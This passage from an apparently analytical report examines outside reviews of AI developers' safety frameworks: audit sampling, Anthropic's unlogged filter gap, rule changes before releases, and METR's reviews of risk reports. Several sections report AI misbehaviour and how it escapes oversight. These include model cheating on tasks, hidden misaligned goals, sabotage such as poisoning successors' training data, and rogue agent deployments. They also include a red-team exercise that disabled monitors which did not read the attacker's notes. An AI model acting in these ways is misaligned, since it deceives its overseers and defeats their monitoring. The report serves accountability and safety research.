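5. **Optimised.** The forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters on chosen measures, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores.

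The company sets a target maturity level, often the third, and complies if it reaches that level. This encourages steady improvement, but it suits recurring work better than a single promise. For example, a high maturity score would not show whether a particular filter was running on a given day.

The choice of method can change the verdict. Suppose Tarn Labs promises to forecast when its models will reach the biology threshold, and it produces three forecasts in a year that managers mostly ignore. A reviewer who grades only against the text of the promise would pass Tarn, because it made forecasts. A reviewer who tests against a control that requires one forecast every quarter would record a deviation. A reviewer who uses the maturity scale would probably place Tarn at level two, below a target of three.

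### How many checks are enough

A reviewer often cannot check every instance of a control. Suppose Tarn requires a manager's written approval for each employee's exemption from the filters, but staff skipped this step in 5% of cases. If a share *p* of all exemptions lacks approval and the reviewer checks *n* exemptions at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, this is about 95%.

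The chance of finding a failure depends on the failure rate. If staff skipped approval in only 1% of cases, a reviewer making 59 checks would have about a 45% chance of finding a failure, and would need 299 checks for a 95% chance. Finding no failures in 59 checks is evidence against a failure rate of 5% or more, but does not prove that there were none. That may be good enough for safety meetings, but not for filters meant to stop someone building a weapon.

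The formula also assumes that the reviewer draws exemptions at random from the whole period and that there are many of them. With only 100 exemptions, five of them faulty, 45 checks would be enough. A quarterly review happens only four times a year, so the reviewer should check all four.

The reviewer must also recognise a failure when they see one. If half of the faulty approvals look genuine, the chance of finding at least one in 59 checks falls from 95% to about 78%.

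Finally, the record must be accurate and complete. If staff granted some exemptions informally and never recorded them, no sample of entries, however large, will reveal them. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change, and may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. A reviewer can partly guard against this by starting from a different source, such as the computer system's list of accounts that bypassed the filters, and looking for an approval for each one.

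### A failure missing from the logs

System logs can be incomplete too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

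A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Because the affected exchanges were not logged, a reviewer could have sampled 59 or 59,000 exchanges from the logs without finding any sign of the problem.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests of the model's defences, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if staff recognised every problem, finding none in a sample of 30 would be compatible with problems in about 9% of the 378.

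Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A reviewer would have good grounds for calling the failure a breach of Anthropic's policy, though The Next Web does not. Since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, provided it combined access controls with monitoring. In this case, nobody was monitoring the traffic, and outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of whom Anthropic says were not adequately screened.

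Anthropic reported the failure itself, which shows that it looked for faults and was willing to publish one, but the failure is still a departure from its framework. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any rival about its own safeguards, though a developer that reports no failures may not have searched for them. A reviewer who only counted failures would therefore penalise the company that searched hardest. It would be fairer to also record when each failure began, how long it lasted and who found it. This one lasted eleven months, and Anthropic said that finding it made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

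### Rules that change before a release

A developer can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Later that month, the company released its first model with ASL-3 protections.

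Anthropic explained that, for this weapons threat, a jailbreak that worked for many users was more likely than theft of the model, and that few employees could steal it. An adherence reviewer would apply the new text from the day it took effect, so they could not count the missing protection as a breach.

The reviewer could still check how the company made the change. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Anthropic spokesperson cited this process to reject the suggestion that the company could update a commitment at any time. The process restricts who can change the policy but includes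 no waiting period, so the company could amend a rule the day before a release.

Anthropic has also changed its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August risk report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift (added ability to do harm) but found that the models did not meet the new threshold. The finding might have been different under the old wording. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is concerned about.

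thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the bar for changing rules should be much higher than it is, especially when an event that would trigger them is approaching. Companies tend to find reasons for an exception when they are in a hurry to release a model, and the purpose of committing in advance was to prevent this. On this view, a developer should sometimes bear the cost of a threshold that it now thinks is mistaken. thezvi accepts that companies must be able to relax a rule when they have good evidence, because otherwise they would never write strict ones.

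An adherence reviewer could list every amendment made during the period, note which releases followed each one, and state whether the company's conduct would also have complied with the old text. The reviewer cannot settle whether an amendment was wise.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

A company can follow the letter of a rule without fulfilling its purpose. Tarn Labs could hold its safety-case meeting after every release but end each one after two minutes. A reviewer who checked only the calendar would pass the company and miss that nobody had discussed the safety case, which the meeting notes or interviews with the people present would reveal.

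A dispute in April 2026 involved a similar gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. Critics argued that the company had given partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before it published its analysis on 7 April, and that this access counted as public deployment. Others replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for any member of the public. On that reading, Anthropic complied with the rule's wording, although outside organisations were already using a model whose risks it had not yet discussed publicly.

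A company can also break a rule as written while arguably serving its purpose. Anthropic reported in its 2024 self-review that it had tested autonomy with tasks it considered stronger than the provisional ones its policy specified. On one reading of the policy, it should also have amended the text. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned, because its methods could not predict a model's abilities that precisely. The company also defended its three-day delay by saying that the extra time had improved the tests.

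Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) concluded from the review that the company needed more flexible policies and a better way to track compliance. Those conclusions may well be right, but an independent reviewer should still record each case as a departure and give the company's reasons beside it. If a good reason could turn a fail into a pass, readers could not tell a company that kept its rules from one that explained its lapses well.

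### When the company and its critics read the text differently

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the framework. The group said that a "high" rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

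OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

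The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked this ability. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which could lead to fines under state law.

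An adherence reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could resolve part of this dispute. The records should show which safeguards were running on the release date, what the autonomy tests found and who accepted the results. They might also show how staff understood the clause before anyone complained. OpenAI's account would be more credible if notes from months earlier showed that staff considered both conditions necessary. It would be less credible if staff had planned for the extra safeguards and adopted the narrower reading only as the launch approached.

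Even complete records might not settle what the clause means, in which case the reviewer would need a rule for whose interpretation to use. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the person in charge of carrying out the policy also decides what it requires. A reviewer who always accepted the company's interpretation would rarely find a breach of an unclear rule, but one who always imposed a different interpretation could fault staff for following a reasonable one in good faith. A workable compromise would be for companies to write down their interpretations before they need them, so the reviewer can hold them to those.

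## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk report

In a risk report review, an outsider reads a developer's written argument about the risk from its models and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This involves neither testing a model nor checking the developer's conduct against its framework. METR published at least five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

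### What the reviewer receives and asks

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic says it wrote about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for duties it might later have under its policy. Anthropic argued that the models posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own and against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

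METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated these claims on the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and whether the reviewers agreed. Rating agreement separately matters because a reviewer may believe a conclusion for reasons the developer never gave. METR also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is one that would probably change the report's main conclusion, and METR found none in its first three reviews.

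METR also assessed how much Anthropic had removed from the public version, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Ordinary readers cannot do this because they see only the public version. thezvi found Anthropic's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, but only on the presumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. A reviewer with both versions can test part of that presumption but still depends on the company for everything that neither version contains.

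### The pilot review, October 2025

METR began work on 20 August 2025 with an unredacted draft. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it used to conclude that Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards above ASL-3.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model to silently lose an ability relevant to the policy's thresholds. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. METR could not publish the answers, but it got permission to put similar questions to employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one, and found no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's.

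The checklist uncovered an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading the chain of thought, and a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out.

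METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this was unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. It found the redactions justified, but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

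Anthropic revised its risk report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the published version lists 12, some of them new. The public therefore got a better risk report but learned little about the faults in Anthropic's first draft.

### The Opus 4.6 review, March 2026

In its next review, METR took a different approach and published separate reviews of the developer's original and revised reports. Anthropic shared a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and revised it by 3 March after seeing METR's comments. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

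For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the five passages redacted from the public version of its report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, but said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

Some of the private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but said staff had checked those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

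In another answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial, and the tests had missed some known misbehaviour. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

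METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release Opus 4.6.

### The automated research review, May 2026

METR's third review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so these could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

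Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The survey also told staff that it was a main input on whether the model had reached ASL-4, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

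Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Three thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up was more likely to lower the result than raise it. METR saw no sign that the five were strongly pressured, but it had only Anthropic's summaries.

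Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its report, the company had counted this missing response as a negative one by writing that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50% after the follow-up and one non-answer. A single response makes little difference to the estimate of risk, but readers of the public report could not have known it was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and again published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes.

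METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically before that point, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without explaining why it would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

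METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

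### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two of its sections separately, one of them on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims in that section, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The section also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not really an independent check.

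METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The reviewers started before Anthropic announced closer access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so they did not have that access.

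METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive other internal data for a wider assessment, conducted inside the company, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The disagreement this time concerned a specific threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for it. The company must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the acceleration, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

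According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private report was less certain. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

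The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could report this only because it had read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it "plausible that [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger is high.

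Shortly before METR's review, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it reported in another filing that it had done so. Neither filing shows whether the company had already met the threshold in July.

### What Anthropic could remove from the reviews

Anthropic had some power over the text of every review.

| Review | Anthropic's power before publication | What changed |
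|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | It reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information. | Anthropic changed nothing. |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | It could redact text or veto publication. | METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about training. |
| Automated research, May 2026 | It could redact text or veto publication. | Anthropic redacted nothing. |
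| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | It could redact text or veto publication. | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits after its feedback. |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on that information. | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. |

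Readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether a veto restrained METR, because they would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked. In March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This gave METR partial protection, since people could have asked why no review had appeared. A reviewer who knows the company can block publication might also soften a criticism in advance, and that would not appear in any record of redactions.

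The right to disclose redactions is more useful when METR can also explain what they affect. Readers lose little if a company removes a product name, but if it removes the main reason for a conclusion, they have to trust the reviewer's judgment and should at least know that.

### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR has also assessed risk across several companies without starting from a company's own report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly capabilities were improving.

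METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that the agents in use in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

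Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that such an attack would be very hard for current models, presumably because they plan in a chain of thought that monitors can read.

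METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report as a whole. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports in March and May.

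Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently for any reason until it had approved any of its information for the report. The public therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw an unfavourable draft. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

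METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices do not make them wrong, but a reader should not treat the absence of criticism of a company as a finding in its favour. A customer choosing between the four companies would learn little about which was safer.

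The report covers how the companies used and monitored AI, so it goes well beyond model testing. But METR assessed the danger from internal agents, not whether each company had followed its own framework, so the report isn't an adherence review.

### When a risk report review checks adherence

A review of a risk report becomes an adherence review when the reviewer asks whether the developer reached a threshold in its framework and, if so, whether it took the required step.

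METR's November finding concerns only whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. To judge whether Anthropic followed its policy, a reviewer would also need to establish what the policy required once Anthropic crossed the threshold, when each duty began, and what the company did. In the February report, for example, Anthropic said it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. A reviewer could establish when staff first had such doubts about a model and check whether the next report was more comprehensive.

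If the duty begins only when Anthropic determines that it has crossed the threshold, METR's disagreement would not by itself show a breach, but the private report would be important evidence of how the company decided. A central estimate just below two might justify concluding that the company had not yet crossed the threshold, but a reviewer should ask whether the decision-makers saw how uncertain the estimate was and whether the policy specified what to do in a borderline case.

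METR's May criticism of the survey could amount to a finding of non-compliance, depending on the text of the framework. If the framework only requires a company to decide whether its model is below a threshold, a company that relies on a poor survey has still complied. If it requires the company to *show* that the model is below the threshold, inadequate evidence is itself a breach, even if the model is harmless.

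Anthropic's policy requires it to publish risk reports, but a reviewer can confirm that a report exists without reading its argument. Reviewing the argument checks adherence only if the policy sets a standard for the argument's quality. The August report also lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the recent changes to Anthropic's policy, so a reviewer could check adherence on that point by comparing the redacted passages with the policy's rules. In the first two reviews, METR instead judged redactions by its four general questions.

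Adherence reviewers and risk report reviewers may also use the same methods. METR caught the miscounted survey response by comparing a sentence in the risk report with what Anthropic had told it in correspondence, and an adherence reviewer might compare public and private accounts too. But METR was checking whether the sentence was accurate, not whether Anthropic had kept a promise.

In the pilot, METR came closest to asking directly about adherence when it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. METR recorded this answer, which is useful to have in writing but is still the company's own account. An adherence reviewer would have asked to see the log of staff reports and spoken to the people who handle them.

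METR's recommendations about the strength of safeguards belong to an adequacy review instead. In its Opus 4.6 review, for example, METR suggested that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should first produce and publish much more evidence. This is a reason not to rush to turn these reviews into compliance checks, and it is persuasive for claims such as "very low risk". It applies less to a promise with a date, a named decision-maker or a required document, because a reviewer can check these while the science of measuring risk is still immature.

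A reviewer who already has the private report and access to staff could check some of those promises with little extra work. But the agreement with the developer has to allow it, and the published review should state which promises the reviewer checked. Otherwise, readers may take the reviewer's agreement that the risk is low as confirmation that the developer followed its framework.

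## What developers have reported about outside involvement

Developers have reported far more outside testing of their models than outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still includes the promise, but neither it nor the web page where Anthropic posts news about the policy (last updated in May 2026) mentions a completed review.

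Outsiders have done more than test models. Since October 2025, METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk, and in early 2026 it examined how four companies monitored the AI agents working inside them. In this work, METR did not check whether the companies followed their safety frameworks.

### The record by company

The widest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The Institute gave the experts public documents and companies' answers to a survey it sent in April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

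Two of the six areas relate to outside involvement. In "risk assessment", the experts grade what companies have done rather than what they have promised. Three of its six indicators concern outsiders: independent review of the developer's own evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report faults. In "safety frameworks", the experts grade how well a company's published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. This amounts to an adequacy review, which the experts can do without an invitation from the company.

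By METR's count, twelve Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025. The Index covers only five of them. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, Magic and G42, so its findings cannot be extended to those companies. It also leaves out Samsung, the only South Korean signatory besides Naver.

The table combines the Index's grades, in which F is a fail, with what companies and their assessors have published.

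| Developer | Risk of its models | Adequacy of its framework | Adherence to its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published results: outside tests, and METR's reviews of its risk reports | Published grade: B−. Readers' comments also led to clearer wording in April 2026 | Promise: an outside review about once a year |
| OpenAI | Published results: outside tests, including METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol. Announced in November 2026: assessments inside the company | Published grade: C+ | Promise: outside audits of security controls only |
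| Google DeepMind | Published result: METR's report of May 2026 on four companies | Published grade: C | The Index recommends an independent audit |
| Meta | Published result: the same METR report. Bug bounties also cover catastrophic risks | Published grade: C− | The Index recommends auditing mechanisms |
| xAI | Published grade for risk assessment: D− | Published grade: D | The company's own word, in a 2025 survey |
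| Z.ai | Published grade for risk assessment: F | Published grade: D− | No published framework to check, according to the Index |
| G42 | Not in the Index | Not in the Index | Promise: an outside review, recorded in May 2025 |

The adherence column contains promises, recommendations and one company's account of itself, but no completed review. The risk assessment grade also covers a company's internal tests, so a low grade does not show that outsiders had no access. Z.ai received a D− for its framework even though the Institute says the company has not published one. The Institute explains that the company's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than voluntary action.

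Outside readers have also prompted a small change to a framework's wording. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. The distinction greatly affects when the company reaches the threshold, since researchers could become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast. But this was informal feedback on a published text, and nobody had been asked to judge whether the whole framework was good enough.

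### What the surveys ask

The imbalance may partly reflect which questions the trackers include. None of the Index's 37 indicators is devoted to outside checks on whether a company follows its framework. One covers the pledge in the Seoul commitments to develop a framework, and another, on risk governance, includes "independent oversight" as one of several items.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has the same emphasis, with six of its 34 questions on external testing before release. The Institute asks who tested the company's most capable public model, and for how long. It lists five levels of access, from the ordinary interface with its filters on to the model's weights or internal activations, and six arrangements for publishing the findings, from evaluators who may publish without the company's approval to findings that stay internal. It also asks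 whether the company keeps logs of what the evaluators typed. In a later question, it asks whether the released model was the same version that went through the final safety tests.

On the main question about adherence, companies choose one of four answers: they have no official framework, implementation is in progress, the framework is "substantially implemented", or it is "fully implemented". A company that chooses "substantially" should name the parts it has not yet put in place. The Institute does not ask who verified the answer. A company could report a thorough outside review only in a comment box, and its multiple-choice answer would look the same as if it had asked one manager.

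The Institute kept the questions largely unchanged for 2026 to compare companies over time. It added detail on model evaluators' independence, asking about their financial and governance ties to the company and whether they depend on it commercially. These are also good questions for adherence reviewers.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has made four smaller revisions since. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises an outside review of its main procedural commitments "on approximately an annual basis".

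The company does not say which commitments count as the main ones, who may carry out the review, what records the reviewer will see or whether anyone will publish the result. The same policy is far more specific about outside reviews of risk reports.

| Term | Review of a risk report | Review of adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Has experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and incentives to be candid | A third party |
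| Approval of the choice | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, after Anthropic has consulted the board | Not stated |
| Timing | Receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and has 30 days to comment | About once a year |
| Material | The report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect legal rights | Not stated |
| Publication | Anthropic asks for a public written report | Not stated |

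Anthropic could therefore keep its promise on adherence by hiring a firm to check a few dates and filing the result, or it could do much more. Outsiders cannot tell from the wording which to expect.

Anthropic must put a risk report through the full outside review process only if the report covers "highly capable" models and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, and GovAI described it as a very high bar when Anthropic introduced the rule in February. Anthropic found in November that it had met this threshold, but it based that finding on expectations for future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts.

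Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish". Yet Anthropic had the right to veto the review that METR published on 20 October 2026. This did not necessarily breach the policy, because Anthropic had not concluded in August that any of its models was highly capable, so the detailed terms probably did not apply unless the Trust had requested the review. An adherence reviewer could ask Anthropic and METR which rules they thought applied.

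### Whether Anthropic's review took place

If the yearly interval began by May 2025, Anthropic should have commissioned its first adherence review by about mid-2026, though the word "approximately" allows some delay.

The result would probably appear on the web page that Anthropic says it will use to "inform the public of any developments" in its policy. As of 26 May 2026, the page contained one account of how well the company had followed the policy, Anthropic's own review from October 2024. The page also described changes in March 2026 to the procedure for staff who suspect noncompliance, which gave them more channels for reports and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These changes could reveal breaches, but the reports go to people at the company.

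The July policy, its change log and the summary of the Index do not mention a completed outside review of adherence either. The summary does credit Anthropic with "commitments for third-party audits."

Anthropic may not have commissioned a review, it may have one under way, or it may have received the result and kept it private. Only the first would break the promise, and only if the delay was longer than "approximately" can reasonably cover. The policy does not require publication, so a private review would satisfy it. A result published after July 2026 would also be missing from these documents.

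A private review would still have some value, because the board and the Trust could learn from it about lapses that managers had missed or played down. It would give customers and legislators no assurance. Under commitment VIII of the Seoul pledge, Anthropic would still have to tell the public that the review existed.

### G42's promise

Homewood and colleagues cite G42's 2025 framework for a similar commitment to commission compliance reviews, but they don't describe G42 as having already commissioned any. Their account shows what G42 had promised by May 2025, but not what its framework requires now. Frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five new versions between February and July 2026, and any of them could have dropped a promise.

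G42 also receives less outside attention than the largest American developers. The Institute chose the Index's nine companies mainly by how capable their models are, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and G42 is not among them. If G42 had commissioned a review and published it only on its own website, the Index would not have included it. Few people would be likely to notice if the company dropped the promise.

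### OpenAI's frameworks and its November statement

OpenAI's promise is narrower. Homewood and colleagues report that OpenAI committed in its 2025 Preparedness Framework to third-party audits of its security controls. Such an audit could show whether OpenAI protects its models from theft, but not whether it ran the required capability tests or whether the right people approved a release.

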